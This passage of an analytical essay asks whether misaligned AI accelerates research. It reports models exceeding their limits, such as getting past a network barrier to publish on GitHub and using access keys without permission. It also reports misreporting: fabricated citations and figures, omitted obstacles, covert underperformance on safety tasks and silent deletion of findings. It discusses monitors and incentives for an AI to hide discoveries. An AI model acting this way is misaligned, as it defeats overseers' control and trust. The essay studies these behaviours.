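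The disproof closely fits the description of an alien hypothesis. It was plausible, and specialists could follow it once it was found, but their beliefs and training had steered them away from it. The model found it while pursuing a goal that people had set, and OpenAI has not linked any of the breaches it describes to this work. The most impressive discovery in the case therefore supports the explanation that people overlook things because of where they direct their attention, and gives no support to the rival idea that breaking rules or having strange goals helps.

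### What PowerCool changed

PowerCool is a much smaller advance. It changes how the learning rate, the size of the adjustment at each training step, falls towards the end of training. Large adjustments make fast progress early on, but they also keep knocking the model past the best values, so developers usually finish with a *cooldown* in which the rate falls. The simplest cooldown follows a straight line. In a power-law cooldown, the rate is

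peak rate × rᵖ

where r is the fraction of the cooldown still to come and p is a number the developer chooses. If p is 1, the line is straight and the rate has fallen to half its peak by the midpoint. If p is 2, it has fallen to a quarter by then, and the model spends more of the cooldown making small adjustments.

The OpenAI model devised PowerCool for a version of the NanoGPT speedrun in which the winner uses the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI research agents, explains in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) that all entrants train the same small model on the same data until it reaches a target error. They may change only how the training program adjusts the model and a few related settings, including the learning-rate schedule. They must also show that their result wasn't just a lucky run.

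The model was told to report only on Slack, but it got around the barrier that kept it off the internet and published PowerCool on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but several participants had already seen it. Six successive record entries, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it. The 2,930-step entry came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which Prime Intellect had left to work on the contest. Claude read the post and used the method.

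The number of steps fell by 4.6% between the first and last of these records, but PowerCool's share of that drop is unclear. Claude's entry combined many changes, and its acknowledgments describe two other methods, Contra-Muon and Soft-Muon, as the backbone of its approach. About 20 steps of its improvement came from retuning and removing components that had been making training worse. The citations are good evidence that people and AI systems found PowerCool useful, but they don't measure how useful it was.

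### What would have happened without the breach

PowerCool existed before the model broke its instructions, so the breach did not contribute to the invention. If the model had obeyed, OpenAI's researchers would have read about the method on Slack and could have decided whether to publish it. The breach only made public a method that OpenAI might otherwise have published later or kept private.

Other people might soon have reached the same idea. *Optimal Learning-Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (Li, Wang et al., February 2026) had already derived a power-law schedule mathematically. It models how training reduces error and finds that, for a class of easier tasks, the best schedule lowers the learning rate to zero along a power curve. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (Dremov, Hägele et al.) had compared cooldown shapes and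 found that some consistently did better than others. Someone in the contest could have tried a curve from this research. Entrants were proposing new methods every few days, so the breach probably brought the public use of PowerCool forward by weeks or months rather than years.

AI agents in the contest also depended heavily on what others published. Prime Intellect ran Claude alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for about two weeks, in roughly 10,000 training runs. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods, and both beat the human records of the time. But when Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline. One public post can therefore help many systems that are better at using ideas than at inventing them. PowerCool would have spread just as well if OpenAI had approved the post.

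Posting a finding without authorisation is also risky, because it skips the step where someone could check whether the finding is dangerous. The learning-rate schedule was unlikely to harm anyone, but the next finding a model publishes against its instructions might be a method for making a toxin.

### Disobedience without strange goals

The model overrode its instructions while working on an assigned task. Its users had forbidden the post, but the contest instructs entrants to submit their results on GitHub. The model followed this general instruction instead of its users' specific one. A system with lasting goals might also publish a discovery, for instance to gain influence, but the events OpenAI describes can be explained without such goals.

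The model may have acted this way partly because it forgot an instruction. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped keep them aligned for longer. A model that forgot the Slack instruction might well follow the contest rules. But forgetting doesn't explain the rest of its behaviour well, because the barrier was still in its way and the model worked for an hour to get past it. Earlier OpenAI models had given up when they met the same barrier.

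This persistence is the most plausible connection between the discoveries and the breach, because a model that drops an approach at the first obstacle would probably have found neither the counterexample nor the way onto GitHub. Bloom attributes the unit distance result partly to the model's "superhuman levels of patience" and its familiarity with a vast range of techniques. Tsimerman suggests that AI systems can explore difficult territory for longer than mathematicians can without being overwhelmed. Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, saw it try ideas from many areas of mathematics and spend most of its effort on counterexamples, which most experts would have considered a long shot.

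But Erdős's conjecture was a different kind of obstacle from the barrier around the model. The conjecture was an opinion about mathematics that nobody had forbidden the model to doubt, whereas the barrier was meant to enforce a decision about what the model was allowed to do. A good human researcher can stubbornly question a conjecture and still respect such a decision, so in principle a model could too.

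Persistence doesn't guarantee good research either. In Prime Intellect's first run, Claude repeatedly said it had run out of ideas and stopped, despite instructions to carry on, and lost about 22 hours. GPT-5.5 hardly ever stopped, but it sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings. Before the two agents exchanged notes, Claude had got down to 3,100 steps and GPT-5.5 only to 3,296. Stopping even helped Claude once, as it discovered Contra-Muon only after the researchers restarted it and it looked at the latest public entries. The comparison covers only two agents, and people intervened around 100 times. It can't settle how much persistence matters, but it is evidence against assuming that the most persistent system will discover the most.

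### The pause and what changed

OpenAI paused its internal use of the long-running model because of PowerCool's publication and other incidents. The company turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. Users can also now inspect long sessions more easily.

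OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low-severity. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other machines on the company's network without a good reason. The reruns could not reproduce the original situations exactly, and the model did not always misbehave in the same way. OpenAI then restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

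If the retrained model is as good at research as before, its disobedience was an avoidable side effect of its ability. If it now gives up on hard problems more often, making it safer also made it less likely to make discoveries. The most direct way to find out would be to compare the model's research before and after the changes, which OpenAI's account does not do.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and other disobedient models

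OpenAI's later experience suggests that it is hard to make a model both persistent and obedient. In late September 2026, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it had also become better at completing complex tasks and less prone to stopping before the work was done. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said it was difficult to let a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope.

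None of this coverage credits GPT-6.1 Astra with any specific discovery. The unit distance result and PowerCool came from a model that OpenAI paused and then brought back into limited use. OpenAI also has more than one unreleased model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes another internal model that got past network restrictions during training on 20 September, which OpenAI said was not GPT-6.1 Astra. The unreleased model behind OpenAI's claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow could be yet another.

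In other incidents, models broke rules to submit answers that looked complete but lacked sound evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an unreleased agent that had to name lakes larger than 5 million square metres. It found the right answers but could not provide the web citation the task required, so it put its own answer online and cited that. Anyone who followed the citation would have found only the agent's own claim. In another test, a model looking for earnings figures in a Californian county used an access key without permission, still failed to find the figures, and made some up.

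## Whether the knowledge would reach people

PowerCool spread quickly because the model made a special effort to publish it and the other participants could understand it. Another discovery might be too hard for people to understand, and the system that made it might keep it secret.

### Using a result without understanding it

A result is legible to the extent that people can understand it, not just confirm it. In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Carter expects poor legibility to become a serious obstacle as AI systems take over more research. He compares these systems to chess engines, whose moves players trust because the engines win, even when nobody can explain the moves. AI systems that mostly shared research with one another might develop their own concepts and conventions. Their discoveries could then be "stranded" among more output than any human institution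 could sort through.

One of Carter's own examples suggests that people can deploy discoveries they can't interpret, although he writes that they can't. Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over more than 70 years, and scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Carter points out that metformin came out of a long series of human experiments, including clinical trials, but doctors could also run trials on an equally poorly understood drug from an AI system. People can use a result without much explanation if it comes as a finished product they can test, but they need to understand it to adapt it to new conditions or work out what to try next.

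### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Researchers can use chess to measure whether people can learn ideas that only a machine has discovered. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted ideas from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

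They define a concept as a concise unit of knowledge that helps whoever learns it to solve a task. To find one, they used both parts of AlphaZero: a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search that looks ahead through possible continuations. The network turns each position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, which they could write as a vector v. They compared a line of play that AlphaZero had chosen with worse lines it had considered, and looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfied

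v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

at every step t. Here zₜ⁺ is the network's list for the position t steps into the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ is its list at the same point in a worse one. The product v · z measures how strongly a position shows the concept, so the chosen line must show it at least as strongly throughout. If AlphaZero chose the line to avoid something, the inequality runs the other way. Keeping v small removes irrelevant detail, because most of its entries become zero.

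The researchers first tried the method on concepts people already had. In positions set aside for testing, the inequality held 99% of the time for concepts about individual pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for concepts from Stockfish, another chess engine. They then looked for difficult ideas by using only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

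The researchers kept a new concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They chose a version that picked the same move as the finished program less than 20% of the time in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to separate learning the concept from getting better at chess in general. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

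The concept also had to be novel. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and as many from games between people. They then tried to reconstruct each concept's vector from the main patterns in each set. The novelty score was

error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

and a concept passed if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error however many patterns the researchers used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that were left, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both filters. Passing meant that a concept was unusual compared with a sample of human games, but some player could still have thought of it before.

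The four grandmasters each began by solving puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations for the same puzzles. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
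| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Every player improved, but each answered only 12 or 16 puzzles per round. The percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the training and 24 afterwards, and the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. The later puzzles may also have been easier, and no comparison group practised on unrelated positions. But the scores may understate what the players learned, since they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

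In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero's choice was to move it to g5 first, provoking the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and then retreat to e3. The pawn's advance left the opponent's king slightly weaker. In one continuation AlphaZero calculated, this was enough for it to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Players already knew how to provoke a pawn, but planning a queen sacrifice around it may have been new. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the training and two of four afterwards. Another concept, which involved playing for space while behind in material, was harder to learn. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle on it but not in a later one.

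Schut and colleagues suspect that people overlook such moves because they learn rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, whereas AlphaZero taught itself without them. Go players had a similar blind spot before AlphaGo's move 37.

The study is good evidence that people can learn some concepts that only a machine had learned, even when shown examples instead of an explanation. It can't show how much they could learn, because the researchers kept only concepts they could teach to another program. Chess is also a favourable case, because the grandmasters had enormous experience of the game and the researchers could use AlphaZero to mark their answers.

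The researchers worked out the concepts from AlphaZero's network and search, so they did not need its cooperation. If similar methods worked on an AI that does research, people might learn from it even if it did not try to teach them. They would need access to its inner workings, and the methods would fail if the system could disguise what it knew.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, an AI system produced a proof that mathematicians could confirm much more easily than they could understand. It concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are used to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its Millennium Prize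 Problems.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite under the Navier–Stokes equations. The fluid starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth external force. A vortex spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, shrinking as it speeds up so that its energy stays finite. Keeping the force smooth is difficult because the terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity (the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion) become very large and have to cancel precisely. A real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so the equations would no longer describe it correctly.

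The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, while proving C or D would show that they can break down. OpenAI claims to have proved both C and D. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* explains that this is the forced version of the problem, so the proof doesn't settle whether a flow could break down without an outside force.

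OpenAI started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It gave all the open problems to a new internal model that was still in training. Many copies of the model worked as agents that could run code, read a stored version of the internet and message one another. The researchers asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.

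They also set easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved a version with no external force in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution and passed useful insights between groups. The group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the effort began. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the cost at $6 million to $10 million, based on OpenAI's public prices.

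People chose the problem and redirected the search as it went on, and OpenAI's account doesn't describe the agents breaking any instructions. The proof is therefore evidence about how well people can understand the work of very capable systems, not misaligned ones.

GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the code compiled as expected and that, as of 22 September, mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct. Quanta Magazine wrote that the result must still hold up to further scrutiny. OpenAI says it does not plan to claim the prize.

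### The dispute over credit

OpenAI later realised that the rumours were about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. The pair had been using AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot, and had shown that the Euler equations can break down when an external force acts on the fluid. Mathematicians saw this result as a step towards the Navier–Stokes problem.

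*OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had found out about their progress and adopted their method. The method, called forcing, came from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that the pair's work had influenced the company's. He said its model had solved the Euler problem in a completely different way, although the Navier–Stokes proof does use a method similar to theirs.

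OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. It recognises that they were first to solve the forced Euler problem, and says it offered to release its own result at the same time as theirs. Buckmaster says the company offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge. He told NPR there was a lot of circumstantial evidence that OpenAI knew more than it admitted. The public accounts don't establish who is right.

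The dispute makes it harder to say how far ahead of people the agents were. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR that everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved. If Buckmaster and Alpöge were close to a full solution, the agents may have found one only a short time before they would have.

The dispute could also slow the flow of knowledge from researchers to AI systems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the central issue as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. If researchers decide they can't, they may keep their best ideas out of the systems most able to develop them.

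### A correct proof that taught mathematicians little

The paper containing the proof is 166 pages long. James Maynard, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones or show how its ideas connect to other areas. He thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting but didn't yet teach mathematicians much.

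This matters because the methods behind the answer are probably more useful than the answer. Buckmaster thinks a deeper understanding of the equations could give mathematicians new tools for complicated flows, which could lead to better models of turbulence and aircraft lift. Knowing only that a singularity is possible does not give engineers those tools.

The unit distance proof, which nine mathematicians cut to a few pages, was much easier to absorb than the Navier–Stokes proof, even though the Navier–Stokes proof built on a method that people had invented. A proof can therefore be hard to learn from because of how it is written, even if its central ideas are not alien. AlphaZero, in contrast, learned without studying human games, yet grandmasters could follow some of its ideas.

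Rewriting takes up the time of a small number of specialists. The agents found the proof in less than four days, but mathematicians were still struggling to read it two weeks after its release. If AI systems regularly produced papers like this, a backlog would build up even if every result was correct. Carter suggests building separate AI systems to explain discoveries, as a "translation layer" between human and AI science. But developers might train these systems on what readers find clear, which could reward explanations that are easy to follow but leave out the real reason a result holds.

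Maynard and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. "Misaligned" here describes a conflict between people. Maynard valued the human understanding behind an answer as well as the answer itself. OpenAI responded on 21 September by announcing an independent advisory group, which includes Hairer, to help review and share new results. The group will not advise the company on how fast to pursue mathematics.

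### When a system would choose to share

OpenAI's agents handed over the proof because producing it was their task. A system that games tests or overrides instructions would often share its main result for a similar reason, because that result earns its score. It would have less reason to mention interesting discoveries it made along the way that didn't count towards the score.

A system with lasting goals would share a discovery only if this helped it achieve those goals more than secrecy would. Suppose Bostrom's paperclip maker discovers a better alloy. Keeping it secret would let the machine make 1,000 extra paperclips. If it tells people, they might build it a new furnace, which would let it make 5,000 extra. Or they might use all the metal for bridges, leaving it with no extra paperclips. If p is the chance that they build the furnace, the machine does better by telling them when

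5,000 × p > 1,000

or when p is above 20%. The decision depends on what the machine expects people to do, and not on whether the alloy would be good for them.

A system would therefore have the most reason to share its discoveries while it depended on people. Many discoveries are useless without laboratories, factories or raw materials that people control. A record of useful and accurate findings could also persuade people to trade with the system, give it more computing power or supervise it less. But these incentives would weaken if the system could build and test things for itself, or expected no further dealings with people.

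Trade would encourage sharing only up to a point. Buyers can't easily judge an idea before they see it, and once they have seen it, they may no longer need to pay. A system could avoid this problem by proving that it had a discovery without revealing how it worked. For example, it could show that it had a fast way to factor numbers by factoring an enormous one. It could also sell a catalyst or a drug and benefit from keeping the theory behind it secret, because people would have to come back for the next one.

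A misaligned AI would have reason to hide some discoveries even from a good trading partner. A discovery might give it an advantage over people or other AI systems, or reveal abilities that would lead developers to restrict it. The model that held back on a chemistry test had this kind of reason. A system might also hide a better method for reading the concepts inside neural networks, because people could use the method to discover its goals. Secrecy would be less valuable if a rival was about to publish the same discovery.

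If this reasoning is right, people would receive a biased selection of a misaligned system's discoveries. They would get many that improved products or solved problems set by users, and few that helped them understand or control AI. They could easily overestimate how cooperative the system was, since they wouldn't see the discoveries it withheld.

### Deleting dangerous findings

In *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) tested whether current models would withhold a discovery. They told each model that it was an autonomous research agent that had made and verified a discovery no human could make in a lifetime. The model had to report its progress to an organisation, and the report was the only message it could send. They also told the model that these reports often leaked to the military.

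Each prompt described one main finding and two or three others from mathematics, biology or physics. Each field had eight possible main findings, five of which were dual-use, meaning people could use them for good or harm. One was a fast method for factoring numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. The prompt never described a finding as dangerous, so the model had to recognize any danger itself and decide what to do.

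OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports when it was told about the leaks. In 57% of the runs, it deleted the finding and did not report it. In one run, it deleted the only copy of the factoring proof, read the routine files and reported only the ordinary results. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 rarely deleted a dangerous finding, and always disclosed it when they did.

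GPT-5.6 may have been trying to protect people. Kezin and colleagues recall the physicist Leo Szilard, who worked out in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and filed a secret patent the next year to keep the idea from spreading. Leaving a weapon out of a report that could leak may be reasonable, but it still conflicts with what the organisation asked for. In Pachocki's terms, a model could fail at goal alignment here because it was following a general principle.

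Hiding the deletion is harder to defend, because nobody can then review the decision or correct it if the finding wasn't dangerous. The argument for hiding it is that admitting to a deletion can reveal too much. Gowers's way of measuring a proof's difficulty helps explain why. Learning that a fast factoring method exists would be a valuable hint to anyone looking for one, even without further details.

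A staged scenario can't show how often models would hide real discoveries. GPT-5.6 had not done the research, and the result it deleted was made up. It may have realised it was being tested, especially since the prompt described an extraordinary discovery and only one, unreliable way to report it. The 93% figure also depends on the warning about the military, so it is a poor guide to ordinary research. The experiment gave no model a strange goal or anything to gain from secrecy, so it is better evidence of how models handle danger than of how a system with lasting goals would behave.

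Models can also leave things out of ordinary reports. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the writer thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes underperformed on safety research without reporting it, though an OpenAI researcher quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* said there was no evidence that this was strategic.

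A laboratory could protect against deletion by automatically copying an AI system's files to a place the system can't change. In the factoring run, this would have preserved the proof. Someone would still have had to look through the files, since nothing in the report suggested there was anything to find.

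## From discoveries to faster technological progress

Even a discovery that people receive and understand may barely change how fast technology advances. Researchers already make many discoveries each year, and turning them into working products takes time. A misaligned AI could also slow progress by displacing human research or by causing an accident that leads to restrictions on other AI systems.

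### The growth of ideas

Many economists describe technological progress with an equation based on a 1995 model by Charles Jones:

new ideas per year = θ · S^λ · A^φ

Here S is research effort, roughly the number of people doing research. A is existing technology, which economists usually infer from how much the economy produces with a given amount of labour and machinery. New ideas count as additions to A, and the constant θ sets how productive research is overall.

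The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas. If λ is 0.5, doubling it produces only about 1.4 times as many, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects new research. When φ is above zero, past discoveries make new ones easier, as a better microscope might. When φ is below zero, they make new ones harder, usually because researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

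Estimates of φ for the whole economy are well below zero. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that, across a range of industries, products and firms, research effort was rising substantially while its productivity fell sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips at the rate known as Moore's Law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

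*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) draws on this work to set λ at 0.75 and φ at −1.4. With these values, once technology has doubled, the same research effort adds only 38% as much to it each year as before (2^−1.4 ≈ 0.38). To keep technology improving at a constant percentage rate, research effort must grow about ninefold every time technology doubles. The supply of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year, enough for technology to improve by about 1.25% a year.

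AI could change this by making research effort grow much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that once AI systems do as much research as people, the combined effort of humans and AI will grow about fivefold a year, even on conservative assumptions. After a decade it would be ten million times larger, enough for more than 300 years of progress at the current rate. By the same calculation, a 600-fold increase would be enough to fit a century of progress into a decade.

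The calculation assumes that λ stays the same however many AI researchers there are. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that λ is above 0.5, and research by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that it could be closer to 1 for AI. Extra human researchers seem to add so little partly because the most able people enter research first, whereas later copies of an AI system would be as able as the first. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a model in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments. In that model, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort raises technological growth to only about 20% a year, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that the case for a tenfold acceleration then "no longer seems clear".

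### When only part of the research serves people

None of these estimates separates research that serves people from research that serves some other goal. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose human research effort is 1 and AI systems do nine times as much. The useful share, u, is the fraction of AI research that serves people. If the AI systems work alongside people, the effort that serves people is 1 + 9u. If they replace human researchers, it is 9u. The table compares the resulting number of useful ideas with the number people would have had without AI, with λ = 0.5.

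| Useful share (u) | Useful effort, AI alongside people | Useful ideas | Useful effort, AI replacing people | Useful ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.2 | 9 | 3 |

If only a tenth of the AI research is useful to people, they still get 40% more ideas as long as human research continues. If the AI systems replace human researchers, people get slightly fewer ideas than they would without AI. Replacement gives people more ideas only when the useful share is above one-ninth.

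In practice, AI systems would probably displace only some human research. People lose out when the fraction displaced is greater than 9u, where u is the useful share of AI research. If u is 0.1, the AI systems would have to displace more than 90% of human research for people to lose out, but if u is 0.02, they would need to displace only more than 18%. Funders might allow that much displacement if they couldn't tell how little of the AI research was useful.

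AI could also make human researchers more ambitious. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* presents an economic model of AI tools that fill gaps between known results. In this model, such tools encourage scientists to choose more novel projects under some conditions, because a distant new result gives the AI a larger gap to fill. But the model assumes that the AI fills the gaps precisely. If a misaligned system filled them with whatever answers scored well, scientists could build on mistakes.

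The useful share may also change over time. Suppose AI research grows fivefold a year, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, and the useful share stays at 0.1. People would then get as much useful research as a fully aligned AI would have given them, but about 17 months later, so a low but steady share would delay progress more than prevent it. But the share could fall, because a system with lasting goals has less reason to disclose discoveries as it becomes less dependent on people. If the useful share fell fivefold a year while total research grew fivefold, useful research wouldn't grow at all.

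The example also leaves out harm, because a system that counts sand and one that designs poisons could both have a useful share of zero.

### Bottlenecks

Speeding up one part of a project only shortens the whole by so much, because the other parts take as long as before. Suppose a 100-day research project consists of 50 days of thinking and coding and 50 days of experiments. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project takes 5 + 50 = 55 days, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the thinking and coding took no time, the project would be only twice as fast.

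Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic. As the company's Claude models wrote more code, human review could not keep up and became the constraint.

Misalignment makes this kind of bottleneck worse. If researchers on the 100-day project need ten extra days to check the AI's work for hidden problems, the project takes 65 days and goes only 1.5 times as fast as without AI. If checking took 45 extra days, AI would save no time.

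Amdahl's law assumes that extra thinking can't make up for a shortage of experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it partly can. They suggest a formula in which

research effort = C^0.7 · P^0.3

where C is cognitive work and P is physical work and equipment. The exponents reflect the fact that about 70% of research spending goes on labour. In this formula, ten times as much cognitive work raises research effort about fivefold with no new equipment, and there is no upper limit. AI systems could spend what would be millions of years of human work on designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. They could also reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations.

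MacAskill and Moorhouse add that rapid progress in subjects such as mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine or particle physics. This argument is weaker because, as they mention in a note, a sector can shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes far more productive. Farming employed a large share of American workers in 1900 and now accounts for less than 1% of the country's output. New theorems might likewise become abundant and very cheap without making up for a shortage of new medicines.

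Manufacturing adds further delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that building a power plant or high-tech factory takes one to three years. They imagine automated factories that can each build another in two years. If three-quarters of them are always building more factories, the total grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half years. This is extremely fast for heavy industry but much slower than copying software, which takes minutes.

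Businesses also take time to adopt technology that already exists. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

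### Getting round human rules

Some delays come from rules that a misaligned system might ignore. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the American drug regulator held a key meeting about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one cause may have been a requirement to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. An AI system that controlled a vaccine factory and ignored the regulator could have started distributing doses on the day of the results. A misaligned system might also build power stations without permission, or run equipment beyond its safe limits, as the AI controlling the tokamak did.

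How much time a system saves by ignoring a rule depends on what the rule is for. Planning rules mostly protect other people, so a system that ignored those rules would build sooner and leave the neighbours with the pollution or the danger. A clinical trial protects people too, but it is also how doctors find out whether a drug works. Selling a drug without a trial would get it adopted sooner, but no one would know its effects.

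A system that cared only about knowledge could learn a drug's effects faster by giving it to huge numbers of people without their consent. Rare side effects would show up sooner with more subjects, some of whom would be harmed. Even then, the system could not find out within a month what the drug does to someone over twenty years, so breaking the rules would remove only some of the bottlenecks.

People would also probably stop a system they caught doing this. While they could still stop it, a system that saved time on one project this way could lose access to every other project.

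### AI research on AI

AI research could be one of the first fields to accelerate greatly, because much of the work is writing code and testing it on computers. Misaligned systems would also have reason to be productive in this field, since better algorithms help with almost any goal.

Cunningham and colleagues examine whether AI could bring about a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI capabilities improve faster and faster without any growth in the number of researchers or chips. The idea is a loop. Better AI makes research more productive, the research finds more efficient algorithms, and these make the next AI better. The loop sustains itself if

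(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1

For the first term, they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, which gives a return of about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 raises the score by around 6.5 points, so the third term is 6.5. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make research at least about 15% more productive.

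To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI had almost no effect on productivity at the start of this period. More recently, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). An increase of 15% per point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive.

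Even 9% is probably too high. The engineers were judging their own productivity, and other technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR reported only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase. A doubling over the same 16 points would mean 4% or 5% per point. But the effect of each point has probably been growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of the paper's contributors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calculation is "very loose" and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

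If an acceleration did begin, it might not last. Some parts of AI training have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Something that AI doesn't speed up, such as the supply of chips for experiments, could also limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

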